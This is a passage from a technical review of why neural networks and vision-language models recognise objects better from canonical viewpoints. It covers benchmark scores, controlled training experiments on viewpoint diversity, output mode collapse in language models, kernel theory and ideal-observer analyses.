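In control tasks, the researchers gave 24 of the models the same pictures and asked whether the monkey's view differs from the camera's. The models were right 90.4% of the time. When asked only to rotate the string, with no monkey involved, they scored 26.1%, about the same as guessing. On the full task, which requires both, they scored 10.3%. The researchers conclude that models have the separate abilities but cannot combine them. For the average model, a simpler explanation is that it cannot do the rotation. The researchers' conclusion fits the stronger models better. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, for example, was always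 right about whether the views differ and rotated 50.5% of the strings correctly, but scored only 33.9% when it had to do both.

### Newer models and harder changes of view

Many of the models above are small or at least a year old. *Same Space or Not* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones, including GPT-6 Astra Pro and Claude Fable 5. Each question showed four pictures of a room from different positions, and the model had to find the one taken after someone had changed something in the room. Guessing would score 25%.

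| Change to the room | GPT-6 Astra Pro | People |
|---|---:|---:|
| Two objects swapped | 92.1% | 97.0% |
| An object removed | 61.4% | 98.0% |
| An object moved | 27.2% | 71.6% |
| An object rotated | 7.2% | 76.0% |
| All six kinds of change | 39.7% | 83.3% |

No other model scored above 25% overall, and the best score for rotated objects was 9.5%. All the questions require comparing views, but a swap changes which object stands where, so a model can do much of the task by recognising the objects. To find a rotated chair, it must work out how much of the change in the chair's appearance comes from the camera's position. Some scores were below chance partly because the researchers included unchanged views that look as if something has changed.

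*RoTA-Bench* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could turn an unfamiliar solid shape, step by step, until its outline matched a target. Twenty students succeeded every time. GPT-5.6-Sol succeeded in 17% of tasks, and none of the other eight models, including GPT-6 Astra, got above 10%. A program that always took the step that most improved the overlap of the outlines solved 39%, while one given the true remaining angle solved them all. Solving every task therefore takes some grasp of the solid shape, not just matching outlines. Because the shapes were new, a shortage of training pictures of those particular objects cannot explain the gap between the models and the students.

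Some models do much better on tasks where a change of camera matters less directly. *ProgressLM* (Zhang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could tell how much of a task a robot had completed. The models saw pictures of the robot carrying out the task, then a single picture from partway through, taken by either the same camera or a different one. Scores measured how well the models' estimates put the pictures in order, with 100 for a perfect order and 0 for no relation to the true order.

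| Model | Same camera | Different camera |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 | 89.4 | 89.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 83.9 | 50.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 43.0 | 28.9 |
| ProgressLM-3B, trained for this task | 93.5 | 88.8 |

GPT-5 kept the order equally well from a new camera, but its average error in estimating progress rose from 14.6% to 20.5%. ProgressLM-3B, which the researchers made by training the small Qwen model on this task, overtook a model 24 times its size. But it also wrongly declined to answer 11.7% of the questions with a different camera, up from 0.1% with the same camera.

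The difficulty also depends on how much a question relies on viewpoint. *SpatialSkill* (2026) reports that, on a test of city scenes, the best model scored 51.9% on taking another perspective, against 87.4% for people. The scores were closer on questions that relied on world knowledge, at 73.4% against 78.6%.

*FlowBench* (2026) provides the strongest evidence that newer models can reason about unseen views. It tests models on the same questions about a changed scene in two conditions, one where they must imagine the change and one where they can see the result. On real photographs, GPT-6 Astra at its highest reasoning setting scored 89.9% when it had to imagine the change and 93.0% when it could see the result. In computer-generated scenes, seeing the result lowered its accuracy by 3.9 points. Vision-language models are therefore not inherently unable to imagine changes to a scene, but Astra's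 poor scores on rotated objects show that success with one kind of change may not carry over to another.

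## Training experiments that vary the amount and spread of the data

Finished models differ in design and size as well as in their training data, so comparing them rarely shows the effect of the data. Some researchers therefore build their own training sets, changing one thing at a time and training a new network after each change. If the number of pictures stays fixed and only the views change, the views must have caused any large change in accuracy. The networks in these experiments are mostly small, because researchers have to train dozens or thousands of them.

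### Filling in a grid of objects and views

In *When and How CNNs Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Category-Viewpoint Combinations*, Madan, Henry and colleagues (2020) tested whether networks can recognise an object from a viewpoint they have seen only with other objects. For example, a network might have seen one car model only from the front and another only from the side, and then have to recognise the first from the side. The researchers arranged their pictures in a grid, with a row for each kind of object and a column for each viewpoint, and set aside one cell in every row and column for testing. The networks therefore saw every object and every viewpoint in training, but never the test combinations.

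Madan and colleagues then trained networks on more and more of the remaining cells while keeping the total number of pictures constant, so a network trained on twice as many cells had half as many pictures per cell. One grid held photographs of six kinds of toy vehicle from six angles, and another realistic computer-generated street scenes with five car models in five ranges of angle. Other grids used handwritten digits in different positions or sizes.

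On every grid, accuracy on the unseen combinations rose substantially as the training data covered more cells. Accuracy on new pictures from the trained cells fell somewhat, because the task had become more varied. (These scores combine naming the object with naming the viewpoint, and neither score taken alone always rose steadily.)

The benefit of extra cells did not come only from those close in angle to the test cells. Madan and colleagues started with the closest cells and added ever more distant ones, and accuracy on the test cells still rose. More pictures of the same cells would probably not have had this effect, because the main training sets were already large enough that adding pictures no longer improved accuracy on unseen combinations. For the street scenes, reaching that point took only 3,400 pictures.

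They also compared a shared network, which used the same layers to identify the object and its viewpoint, with a design that used a separate network for each task. The shared network did as well or slightly better on combinations seen in training, but the separate networks did much better on unseen ones. The separate networks still beat an enlarged shared network with eight times as many neurons (the network's small computing units), so their advantage did not come from having more neurons.

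To name a car from any side, a network must ignore the viewpoint, while to name the viewpoint it must ignore which car it is. Madan and colleagues measured how well individual neurons did one or the other. For a neuron that responds most to one kind of object, let *a* be its average response to that object and *b* its average response to the others, on a scale from 0 to 1. Then

selectivity = (*a* − *b*) / (*a* + *b*)

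invariance = 1 − (highest − lowest response to the preferred object across viewpoints)

specialisation = √(selectivity × invariance).

For example, if a neuron's average response is 0.8 to kettles and 0.2 to everything else, its selectivity is 0.6. If its response to kettles stays between 0.7 and 0.9 across all viewing angles, its invariance is 0.8 and its specialisation is 0.69. If the response instead ranges from 0.4 to 1, specialisation drops to 0.49.

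Specialisation rose as the networks trained on more cells and was higher in the separate networks. The researchers did not alter specialisation directly, so this is only a correlation, but it suggests why shared networks do worse. Vision-language models also have to name objects and judge their orientation from the same features, which may partly explain why they are so much worse at judging orientation.

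### The same number of pictures from more angles

In *Viewpoint Diversity Improves Convolutional Neural Network Generalization and Robustness*, Luo and Müller (2025) ran a simpler version of this experiment. They used 1,544 computer models of objects in 32 categories to make four training sets of about 185,000 pictures each. The first set showed every object from a single fixed view, the second covered a narrow range of angles, the third covered a wider range, and the fourth covered all angles. They trained one network on each set.

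The network trained on the fixed view scored 99.3% on new pictures from that view, but only 15.6% on other views. On views outside their training range, the network trained on the narrow range scored 28.9% and the one trained on the wider range scored 62.2%. The network trained on all angles scored 93.0% on new pictures. The paper also reports a score of 90.3% for it on unseen views, although no view was truly new to it. Compared with the fixed-view network, it scored about six points lower on new pictures from familiar views but far higher on the other views. With one network per training set, small differences could be due to chance, but these are large.

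Luo and Müller also conclude that varied viewpoints make networks more robust to corrupted pictures, such as blurred ones. Their results support this only for views that the fixed-view network wasn't trained on. Under mild corruption, the fixed-view network scored 62.7% on its own view, and the network trained on all angles scored 37.1% on that view. On the other views, the fixed-view network scored 7.6% and the all-angle network scored 34.4%.

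The fixed-view network also learned faster, but what it learned did not carry over to other views. Pereira and colleagues predicted that a narrow set of views, like the one toddlers choose, would teach shape more efficiently than a complete set. This experiment is only a limited test of that prediction, because a single fixed view is much narrower than what a toddler sees while turning a toy.

### Which unseen orientations a network can reach

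Average accuracy over all unseen views can hide that a network recognises some of them well and others not at all. Cooper, Harari and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Neural Network Mechanisms for Generalization to Objects in Novel Orientations*, therefore measured accuracy separately for each orientation. They trained networks to tell apart 50 similar objects, such as airplanes. The networks saw some of the airplanes in every orientation and the rest only in a narrow range of orientations, for instance with their noses pointing down. The researchers then tested whether the networks could recognise these partly seen airplanes in other orientations, where guessing would be right 2% of the time.

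Accuracy rose as the researchers increased the number of fully seen airplanes from 10 to 40, again without adding pictures. But the improvement was mainly in orientations that looked like the trained ones rotated within the picture. The networks also handled small turns in any direction, and sometimes views with a similar outline, such as an airplane from behind after training from the front. In the other orientations, their average accuracy was no better than guessing.

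To test this description, Cooper and colleagues turned it into a formula. Any two orientations of an object differ by a single rotation about some axis. If *c* is the direction of the line of sight and *e* the axis of the rotation from a trained orientation to a new one θ, both with length 1, then

*E*(θ) = max |*c* · *e*|,

where the maximum is over all the trained orientations. *E* is 1 if the camera could produce the new view just by rolling, and 0 if the object would have to turn entirely in depth. Combined with similar measures for small turns and matching outlines, this predicted which orientations the networks would recognise, with a correlation above 0.8 in every main experiment.

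The networks recognised airplanes they had seen in every orientation during training almost perfectly, even in the orientations where they failed on other airplanes. Those views therefore contained enough detail to tell the airplanes apart, so missing information cannot explain the failures. Halving the data or starting from a network already trained on ImageNet did not change the pattern. This is good evidence that networks generalise only to views close to those they were trained on, if rotations of those views within the picture also count as close.

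Siddiqui, Krueger and Breuel (2023), in *Investigating the Nature of 3D Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, asked what networks learn about an object's shape from a few views. They considered three possibilities:

- **Matching in two dimensions.** The network compares a new picture with the nearest one it has seen, so it should recognise only similar views.
- **A three-dimensional model.** The network works out the object's full shape, so a few views should be enough for it to recognise the object from any angle.
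- **Blending views.** The network treats a new view as a weighted mixture of views it has seen, so it should cope with any turn about the axis used in training.

The researchers used up to 10,000 randomly bent paper clips, which hide very little of themselves as they rotate. They trained the networks on views of each clip rotating about one axis, then tested them on rotations about all three.

With one or two training views per clip, the networks behaved as if matching pictures. With three or more views spaced evenly around the circle, they recognised intermediate views far better than picture matching would predict. But even with 12 views of each of 10,000 clips, they failed when a clip turned about a new axis, so they had not built a full three-dimensional model. The results best fit the explanation that the networks blend training views, though not perfectly. For wire objects, blending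 should also work beyond the range of the training views, but the networks did poorly there unless that range was already wide. Chairs gave similar results.

The range of views mattered more than their number. Networks trained on up to 21 views of each clip, all within 30 degrees of the starting position, failed outside that range. Networks trained on three views, at −60, 0 and 60 degrees, did much better, even on views from behind, but only when they had learned many different clips. They must have learned something about how clips in general look different as they turn.

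Siddiqui and colleagues found rotation within the picture especially hard for networks, but Cooper's networks generalised to it best, probably because they had seen some objects in every orientation. Siddiqui's networks had seen no clip rotated that way. When Siddiqui and colleagues randomly rotated the training pictures, their networks improved on such rotations but not on turns in depth about an untrained axis. Abbas and Deny had suspected that random rotation in training explained Noisy Student's good results on unusual poses. If Siddiqui's small networks are a guide, random rotation would have helped Noisy Student mainly with tilted objects, and less with objects showing a different side.

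### Whether common classes help rare ones

In *Do Deep Networks Transfer Invariances Across Classes?*, Zhou, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) tested whether a network trained on a long-tailed collection learns from the common kinds of object that rotation does not matter, and then applies this to the rare ones.

They used Kuzushiji-49, a collection of characters from old Japanese handwriting, and rotated every picture once by a random angle. They then removed pictures until the most common character had 4,828 pictures and the rarest had 5, leaving 7,864 in total. Some characters may be harder than others, so they made 30 versions of the training set, each with the characters in a different random order of frequency, and trained a network on each version.

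Accuracy alone would not show whether a network ignores rotation, so Zhou and colleagues measured how much its predicted probabilities changed when they rotated a test picture. If *P*(*j* | *x*) is the probability the network gives to character *j* for picture *x*, and *x*′ is the same picture after a random rotation, the measure is the average of

Σⱼ *P*(*j* | *x*) log [*P*(*j* | *x*) / *P*(*j* | *x*′)].

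The sum is zero if rotation does not change the network's probabilities. If a network is choosing between two characters and its probability for the right one drops from 90% to 50% after the rotation, the sum is 0.37.

The rarer a character was in the training data, the more the networks' predictions changed when it was rotated. The same was true in two other experiments, which varied background brightness or stroke thickness. The networks had thousands of examples showing that these changes do not affect which character an image shows, but they applied this much less to characters they had rarely seen.

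Rare characters had fewer original pictures than common ones, so the network saw less variety in their handwriting, and they also appeared at fewer angles. To separate these two effects, Zhou and colleagues made new training sets in which every character had exactly five originals. Common characters had more pictures only because the researchers rotated their five originals many more times. The network's predictions for common characters were still more stable, so the variety of rotations matters even when the variety of handwriting is the same.

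This control doesn't separate the variety of rotations from the number of pictures, because common characters still had more of both. Delayed resampling helps separate them. The network first trains on the data as they are, and later draws every character equally often, so it sees each picture of a rare character many more times. This made predictions more stable for characters with the same number of pictures, but predictions were still much less stable for rare characters than for common ones.

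Resampling is only a partial fix because it repeats the same pictures. If a character has five pictures, each from a different angle, the network trains on those five angles repeatedly without learning what the character looks like from any other. On a long-tailed collection of German traffic signs, resampling even lowered average accuracy across the classes from 68.9% to 64.5%.

It was unclear from the invented kettle collections whether the small number of sideways kettles or their small share would cause more trouble. Resampling changes the share without adding new pictures. It closed some of the gap for the characters, so the share seems to matter. But most of the gap remained, which suggests that the lack of different examples probably matters more.

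Cooper's networks applied what they learned about rotation to other objects, and the difference from Zhou's result may be due to the training data. Cooper's networks had 4,000 pictures of even the partly seen airplanes, and up to 40 of the 50 airplanes appeared in every orientation. In Zhou's sets, the frequencies fell so steeply that only about six of the 49 characters had more than 100 pictures. Networks may need to see many different things rotated before they treat rotation as irrelevant in general. Siddiqui's finding that more clips helped is consistent with this, but none of these studies tested it by varying the number of well-covered characters.

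### Output less varied than the data

These experiments all concern the canonical advantage. Default outputs, such as "oak" when asked to name a tree, need separate experiments because a model's answers can be less varied than the data it learned from. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) studied how this difference in variety depends on the amount of data in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*.

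They measured variety by the chance that two independent answers to the same question are identical. If answer *a* has probability *p*(*a*), this chance is

*C*(*p*) = Σ *p*(*a*)²,

and the ratio *R* = *C*(model) / *C*(data) shows whether the model repeats itself more than its data do. If people name ten trees equally often, two of their answers match 10% of the time. A model that answers "oak" 60% of the time and divides the rest equally among the other nine trees would match itself 38% of the time, so *R* would be 3.8.

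Skobelev and colleagues invented two languages in which they knew the exact probability of every next word. For each language, they trained 100 small GPTs, which are built like the models behind chatbots, on each of 100 amounts of data. That made 10,000 models per language, enough to separate errors that the models had in common from errors that varied at random. If *b* is the average error across models for each word, then

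average *C*(model) − *C*(data) = variance + Σ *b*(*a*)² + 2 Σ *p*(*a*) *b*(*a*).

The variance is how much the models' probabilities differ from one another. It cannot be negative, so random error makes models more repetitive than their data even if they are right on average. Suppose the data contain two answers equally often, so that two draws match 50% of the time. One model learns probabilities of 70% and 30%, and another learns 30% and 70%. Their average is right, but two draws from either model match 58% of the time. Only the last term can be negative and make models more varied than their data.

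In one language, the models started from random settings, and their output was too varied with the least data but too repetitive with most larger amounts. In the other, the models started out favouring 32 common words. After training on only 500 sequences, their outputs matched each other about 4.5 times as often as samples from the language did. More data brought the models closer to the language's own rate.

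The researchers then trained four existing language models further on people's answers to three opinion surveys. Three of the models started out too repetitive, with typical values of *R* between 1.6 and 2.9. With more than about 3,000 training answers, all four were within 10% of the human level on every survey. Small amounts of data could make a model worse, and one model's *R* rose from 0.99 to 2.22 on the US General Social Survey before recovering. Training on people's solutions to programming problems also moved the models, including two that had been too varied, towards the human level.

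Enough examples of the desired range of answers can remove a language model's narrow default, so the default is not fixed. Random error cannot be the main reason so many models answer "oak", because it would lead different models to favour different trees, and nearly all the answers Parikh collected were the same. Those models must share a cause, such as similar data or similar later training. Skobelev and colleagues note that training on people's preferences can leave a bias that more data of the same kind would not remove. A model that perfectly imitates lopsided data will also be just as lopsided, so matching the data's variety doesn't make the output even.

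### Training on hard views

Photographing every object from every angle is expensive, so some researchers look for the views that would help most. ViewFool builds a 3D representation of an object from several photographs, then searches for viewpoints from which a network misidentifies it. In *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training*, Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2023) train the network on these hard views to reduce such errors. *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2023) has the same aim.

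According to Ruan and colleagues, ViewFool does not find a diverse enough set of hard viewpoints, so they designed a more efficient search for varied ones. Siddiqui's results suggest that this diversity matters, because networks learned little about other views from many views within a small range. The method also needs several photographs of each object. Some of the hardest views are accidental, and training on them could teach a network to guess the most likely object. This is useful if the same objects are likely later, but the network would be relying on a default rather than recognizing objects better.

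### Making new examples of rare cases

Zhou and colleagues tried to give rare classes the variety that resampling could not. They trained a second network, without class labels, to alter pictures in the ways that pictures in the collection differ from one another, then used it to make new versions of the rare classes' pictures. The table shows average accuracy across the characters when they combined these pictures with delayed resampling. For the last row, they replaced the second network with the program they had used to make the data.

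| Training method | Varied stroke thickness | Varied background |
|---|---:|---:|
| Delayed resampling | 39.5% | 42.2% |
| With learned alterations | 49.2% | 50.0% |
| With the true alterations | 53.6% | 44.2% |

For backgrounds, the learned alterations worked better than the true ones, perhaps because the second network had also learned how handwriting varies. On the traffic signs, the learned alterations raised accuracy from 64.5% to 75.2%, and from 77.3% to 81.4% when used with the best training method tested.

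The altered pictures were of poorer quality than the originals, and using them for every class could lower accuracy on the common classes, so Zhou and colleagues used them only for classes below a certain size. They found no improvement on iNaturalist, a collection of pictures of over 8,000 species, perhaps because the second network had trouble altering a picture without changing which species it showed. They did not try to learn rotation this way because they knew of no successful example with that kind of network. To turn an object in depth, such a network would have to generate the side hidden in the original picture.

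### Imitating rare camera positions

Another approach takes rare arrangements of views from well-photographed places. Li, Xiangli and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Tail Internet Photo Reconstruction*, did this for models that reconstruct a place in three dimensions from photographs. Tourists have photographed a few landmarks from almost every viewpoint, but about 418,000 places in MegaScenes, a large collection of internet photographs, have fewer than 50 usable pictures, and about 7,000 have more. Places with few pictures make poor training examples because nobody can reliably work out their true shape from so few.

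Li and colleagues therefore started from the well-photographed places. They checked the existing reconstructions and discarded the faulty ones, leaving 1,865 reconstructions with 440,000 pictures in a collection called MegaDepth-X. For each place, they grouped photographs that showed much the same part of it, then picked a few from different groups and far-apart positions. The model had to reconstruct the place from those few pictures, and the full set provided the correct answer.

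They further trained an existing model, π³, on this collection. The table shows how often it estimated the rotation between two cameras to within five degrees on test sets of widely scattered pictures.

| Further training of π³ | Correct to within 5° |
|---|---:|
| None | 75.3% |
| Scattered and overlapping pictures, faulty places included | 81.1% |
| Clean data, overlapping pictures | 85.8% |
| Clean data, random pictures | 85.9% |
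| Clean data, scattered pictures | 86.0% |
| Clean data, scattered and overlapping pictures | 86.4% |

Carefully imitating rare camera positions did only half a point better than picking photographs at random. Most of the gain came from the collection itself and from removing the faulty places. A random selection of photographs taken from all sides of a landmark already covers a wide range of views, so a cleverer method may have had little to add. The test also slightly favoured the method, because the researchers chose the test pictures with the same procedure.

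Performance on other kinds of scene was mixed. On RealEstate10K, which consists of videos of homes, π³ became slightly worse at judging which way the camera had moved (from 79.6% to 77.8%), while another model, VGGT, improved from 62.3% to 71.9%. Reconstructions of ETH3D, a standard test set whose images look less like internet photographs, became less accurate.

### Which kind of variety works

Suppose someone could add 10,000 pictures to the large, uneven collection of kettles. These experiments suggest that more upright kettles would do almost nothing for the unusual views, and that extra copies of the 40 sideways ones would help a little. New photographs of kettles from below, from behind and on their side should help most, especially if they cover the whole range of angles. If such photographs are hard to get, pictures of many other objects in every orientation should help somewhat,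 but mainly with kettles tilted within the picture.

It is less clear whether an even spread of views would remove the canonical advantage altogether. Cooper's networks came close to perfect accuracy on the airplanes they had seen in every orientation, so no view was at much of a disadvantage. But they had 4,000 pictures of each airplane and only had to recognise the same 50 objects. Naming a kettle of a new design from below is harder, because the network must allow for an unfamiliar shape as well as an unusual view. The network that Luo and Müller trained on all angles averaged 93.0% on a task with more objects, but they do not report whether its errors were concentrated in particular views.

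## Theories of why the preference remains

Training on more views helps, but the experiments do not show why a network that has seen some sideways kettles still does worse on them than on upright ones. We can state each of the four explanations given at the start precisely enough to calculate its predictions, and the predictions differ.

### Unequal shares

Training adjusts a network to make its average loss small, where the loss is a number for how wrong an output is. In the notation of Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, training looks for the settings θ that minimise

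(1/*N*) Σ ℒ(*f*_θ(*x*ᵢ), *y*ᵢ),

where *x*ᵢ is a training picture, *y*ᵢ is its correct answer, *f*_θ(*x*ᵢ) is the network's output and ℒ is the loss. Every picture counts equally, so a view counts in proportion to the number of pictures that show it.

Suppose that 950 of 1,000 kettle photographs show the kettle upright and 50 show it on its side. Then

average loss = 0.95 × (upright loss) + 0.05 × (sideways loss).

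Suppose 95% of the kettle photographs in a training set show the kettle upright and 5% show it sideways. If a change to the network lowers the upright loss by 0.02 and raises the sideways loss by 0.30, the average loss changes by 0.95 × (−0.02) + 0.05 × 0.30 = −0.004. Training therefore favours the change, even though it raises the sideways loss by far more than it lowers the upright loss. If half the photographs showed sideways kettles, the same change would raise the average loss by 0.14, and training would disfavour it.

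Collecting ten times as many photographs in the same way gives 9,500 upright kettles and 500 sideways ones. The weights are still 0.95 and 0.05, so the harmful change still lowers the average by 0.004. The extra 450 sideways photographs may help in other ways, but they don't change this trade-off.

The example assumes that the network can only improve on one view by getting worse on the other, which may not be true of a large network. If the network can bring both losses to zero, their average is zero whether the weights are 95 and 5 or 50 and 50, so the same settings are best in both cases. This may be one reason why Abbas and Deny found that larger training sets helped with unusual poses only when the network was also large.

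A large network solves only part of the problem. Training moves in small steps, and at the start the sideways photographs contribute only about a twentieth of each step, so the network will probably learn them later than the upright ones, or not fully if training stops early. Even with zero loss on the training pictures, a network could have memorised all 50 sideways photographs and still fail to recognise a different kettle on its side.

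In experiments by Zhou and colleagues, showing rare characters more often closed only some of the gap, so frequency in the training data cannot fully explain the preference.

### Generalising only to nearby poses

In *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data*, Perin and Deny (2024) ask whether a network that has seen some objects in every pose and others in only some poses can generalize to the missing poses. They introduce the question with a comparison like that of a child who can turn a toy over and see it from every side but will see a wardrobe only from the front.

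Researchers have studied this question mathematically using networks with infinitely many neurons in each layer. Under certain assumptions about the starting values, training such a network is equivalent to a much simpler method called kernel regression. Kernel regression compares a new picture with every training picture and combines the training labels according to how similar the pictures are. The network's design determines the measure of similarity, called the kernel, and training does not change it.

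The argument then goes as follows:

1. Take one picture each of two digits, say a 4 and a 7, and rotate each through *N* equally spaced angles. This gives 2*N* pictures. Label the 4s +1 and the 7s −1.
2. Arrange the pictures in a circle so that the digits alternate: 4, 7, 4, 7 and so on. Assume that the similarity of two pictures depends only on how many places apart they are.
3. Remove one picture and predict its label from all the others.
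4. Use a Fourier transform to break the pattern of similarities into waves of different frequencies. Each frequency *k* has a number λₖ, called an eigenvalue, which is large if the kernel easily produces labels that vary at that frequency.

The correct labels go +1, −1, +1, −1 around the circle. This is the fastest wave that fits, with frequency *N*, and kernel regression finds fast waves difficult because it tends to give similar labels to neighbours. The error for the missing picture is

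ε = λ_*N*⁻¹ / ⟨λ⁻¹⟩,

or the inverse of the eigenvalue at the highest frequency, divided by the average inverse over all frequencies. The predicted label is the correct one multiplied by 1 − ε. If ε is 0, the prediction is perfect. If ε is more than 1, the prediction has the wrong sign and the network chooses the wrong digit.

The smallest case has two poses of each digit and is easy to work out by hand. Let *a* be the similarity between neighbouring pictures, which show different digits, and *b* the similarity between the two poses of one digit. Each picture has a similarity of 1 to itself. The four eigenvalues are 1 + 2*a* + *b*, 1 − *b* (twice) and, at the highest frequency, 1 − 2*a* + *b*. In the three invented examples below, the correct label for the missing picture is +1.

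| Similarity of different digits (*a*) | Similarity of the same digit's poses (*b*) | Error (ε) | Predicted label |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 2.29 | −1.29 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.82 | +0.18 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.26 | +0.74 |

In the top row, the missing 4 looks more like the 7s than like the other 4, and the prediction is wrong. Making the digits less alike raises the eigenvalue at the highest frequency, which shrinks the numerator enough to get the sign right. Bringing the poses of each digit closer together lowers the middle eigenvalues, which increases their inverses and so enlarges the denominator. Perin and Deny call these two factors class separation and density. Dividing a full turn into more angles has the same effect as the larger *b*, because each pose has closer neighbours.

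Real digits do not alternate as neatly as step 2 requires, so the researchers averaged the similarities to make them fit. The formula still closely tracked the exact calculation for randomly chosen pairs of digits.

The formula depends only on which pictures are similar to the missing one. No part of it corresponds to learning that rotation does not matter, so seeing 7s in every pose does not teach the network to ignore the rotation of a 4. Similarity can also mislead. Perin and Deny point out that an upside-down 4 may look more like a 6 than like an upright 4.

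They then tested ordinary networks of finite size on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They rotated every picture to eight angles, 45 degrees apart, and trained the networks on all of them except the upright pictures of one digit. Three kinds of network did about as well on new pictures in the trained poses as on the training pictures, but much worse on the missing upright digit. The researchers repeated this for each of the ten digits. Training for more than 1,000 passes through the data did not help.

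The networks did better with more closely spaced angles, and with enough of them they succeeded. The improvement was gradual, without the sudden jump one might expect if a network had learned the rule that rotation is irrelevant. In a smaller version with 13 pictures of each digit, the theory roughly predicted how a trained network's accuracy rose with the number of angles.

These networks failed on upright 5s, the most ordinary view of the digit, because that view was missing from their training data. They had no general preference for upright digits. If local generalisation is the main cause of the canonical advantage, the advantage comes from what people photograph, and training on mostly upside-down kettles would produce the opposite preference.

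A network need not learn an invariance that its designers have built in. Some image networks slide small filters across the picture and average the results over all positions, so their output is the same wherever the object is. For shifted digits, the theory gives such a network an error of exactly zero, and the experimental results matched. Averaging over positions does not guarantee the same for rotation, but the errors on rotated digits were also very low, although the formula matched the exact calculation less well here. Perin and Deny suspect that the network detects similarities in small parts of the digits that remain after rotation, but they have no full theory of this.

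The theory's biggest limitation is that it assumes a fixed kernel, meaning a measure of similarity between pictures that stays the same during training. In networks of ordinary size, this measure changes as the network learns features suited to its task, especially in the first few passes through the data. Two pictures that start out far apart could end up close together. Perin and Deny say they cannot rule out that such networks sometimes learn a symmetry, for example on larger datasets such as ImageNet.

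A kernel method that does learn features suggests how this could work. *Breaking Data Symmetry is Needed For Generalization in Feature Learning Kernels* (2026) tested the method on addition that wraps around at 29, as hours wrap around at 12. The researchers started it with features that already followed one mirror symmetry of the problem, then trained it on half of all the sums. It memorised those sums and generalised only to others that the symmetry linked to them. Features can evidently extend an answer to a distant example, but here the researchers had supplied the symmetry from an earlier round of training.

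Some object experiments also fit poorly with a purely local account. Madan and colleagues found that training even on views far from the missing ones improved accuracy on the missing ones, which similarity between pictures alone would not predict.

The theory also covers only rotation within the picture, and only poses that are missing from the training data rather than rare. Perin and Deny expect turns in depth to be at least as hard for the same networks, but have not tested this. Kernel regression fits every training picture exactly, so adding a second copy of a picture changes nothing. The partial success of resampling therefore needs another explanation, such as unequal shares.

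But the theory helps explain why networks need so much data. If a network can handle only poses close to those it was trained on, its training data must cover most of the many combinations of object, view and background.

### Views that show too little

Some views would remain hard for a perfect learner with perfectly even data. Tjan and Legge (1998), in *The viewpoint complexity of an object-recognition task*, separated the difficulty of a task from the weaknesses of whoever performs it by calculating the results of an ideal observer. This is a program that has every view of every object in memory and makes the best possible use of them. Its only handicap is random noise in the picture. For each object *i*, it calculates

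*L*(*i*) = Σⱼ *p*(*T*ᵢⱼ) exp(−‖*R* − *T*ᵢⱼ‖² / 2σ²)

and chooses the object with the highest total. *R* is the noisy picture, *T*ᵢⱼ is view *j* of object *i*, *p*(*T*ᵢⱼ) is how common that view is, and σ is the strength of the noise. Stored views that closely match the picture add a lot to the total, and others add almost nothing.

Without noise, the ideal observer makes mistakes only when two objects can produce identical pictures. *Active Perception for Ambiguous Objects Classification* (2021) deals with robots that have to tell apart boxes whose backs look the same. If two such boxes are equally common and the training data show every side equally often, the best possible score is 100% from the front and 50% from the back, no matter how many photographs are added. The researchers left the ambiguous views out of training and had the robot move its camera to another side.

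A view can also be misleading without being identical to a view of something else. Vision researchers often assume that a viewer is not in a special position relative to a scene. In *The Generic Viewpoint Assumption in a Framework for Visual Perception*, Freeman (1993) used this assumption to calculate how likely a view is under each interpretation. Suppose a rod looks like a thin line from half of all directions, and a painting does so from one direction in 50. If rods and paintings are equally common and every direction is equally likely, a thin line is 25 times as likely to be a rod. The best policy is to answer "rod" for every thin line, which is wrong for every painting seen edge-on. Training data spread evenly across objects and directions would not change this, because the ratio follows from the objects' shapes.

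Networks that reconstruct shapes have trouble with ambiguous views. *ShapeCodes* (2017) describes a network that takes one view of an object and generates the others. Views from straight above and below were consistently poor starting points, since very different objects can have the same outline from there. When a view fitted several possibilities, the network produced a blurry average of them, which keeps the typical error small but matches none of the possible objects. *Learning to Reconstruct Shapes from Unseen Classes* (2018) trained a network on chairs, cars and airplanes and tested it on 100 tables, each viewed from 200 evenly spaced directions. Its reconstructions were worst for accidental views.

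How much a view reveals depends on what else the object might be. Tjan and Legge measured this by a task's view complexity, the number of views of each object that the ideal observer must store before adding more makes no difference. A high number means that each view gives little information about the others.

| Three objects to tell apart | Views needed per object |
|---|---:|
| Simple geometric shapes | 700 |
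| Car parts | 920 |
| Faces, upright and not from behind | 3,400 |
| Faces, tilted at any angle but not from behind | more than 25,000 |
| Bent wires | more than 25,000 |

The same object can be easy in one set and hard in another. A cone needed 65 views when the alternatives were a wedge and a cylinder, but 420 when a pyramid replaced the cylinder. A bent wire needed only 12 views alongside a wedge and a cylinder, because nothing else in that set looked like it. So which views are uninformative depends on the alternatives. A kettle seen from above may be unmistakable among ten kitchen objects and ambiguous among ImageNet's 1,000 categories. It also depends on the task, since the front views that Stewart and colleagues found best for noticing a turn are not the best for naming objects.

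The information account has failed one direct test in people. Liter and colleagues ran the ideal observer on the objects from their naming experiment, using up to 24,576 views spread evenly over the upper half of a sphere. For animals with normal shading, the region around the back view was no less distinctive than the region around the three-quarter view, yet people were slower to name animals from behind. Silhouettes also had lower view complexity than shaded pictures, although people found some of them harder. The pictures must have contained information that people did not use efficiently. (The ideal observer had an easier job in one respect, because it only had to choose among nine known objects.)

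Networks may have a similar problem. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* reports that adding three-dimensional shape cues to pictures of objects improved all five networks more on canonical views than on unusual ones. If networks do badly on unusual views because those pictures contain too little information, one might expect the extra cues to help most there. The result is not decisive, because such cues cannot reveal a hidden surface, but it suggests that a network also has to learn how to use the information in an unusual view.

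Missing information is still the best explanation for errors on accidental views, where image models agree far more than they do on other hard views. But it cannot explain errors on upside-down pictures.

### Returning to the usual answer

The explanations so far concern how well a network interprets an image. Even a network that interprets an image fairly well can give the usual answer, because its prior expectations outweigh the visual evidence.

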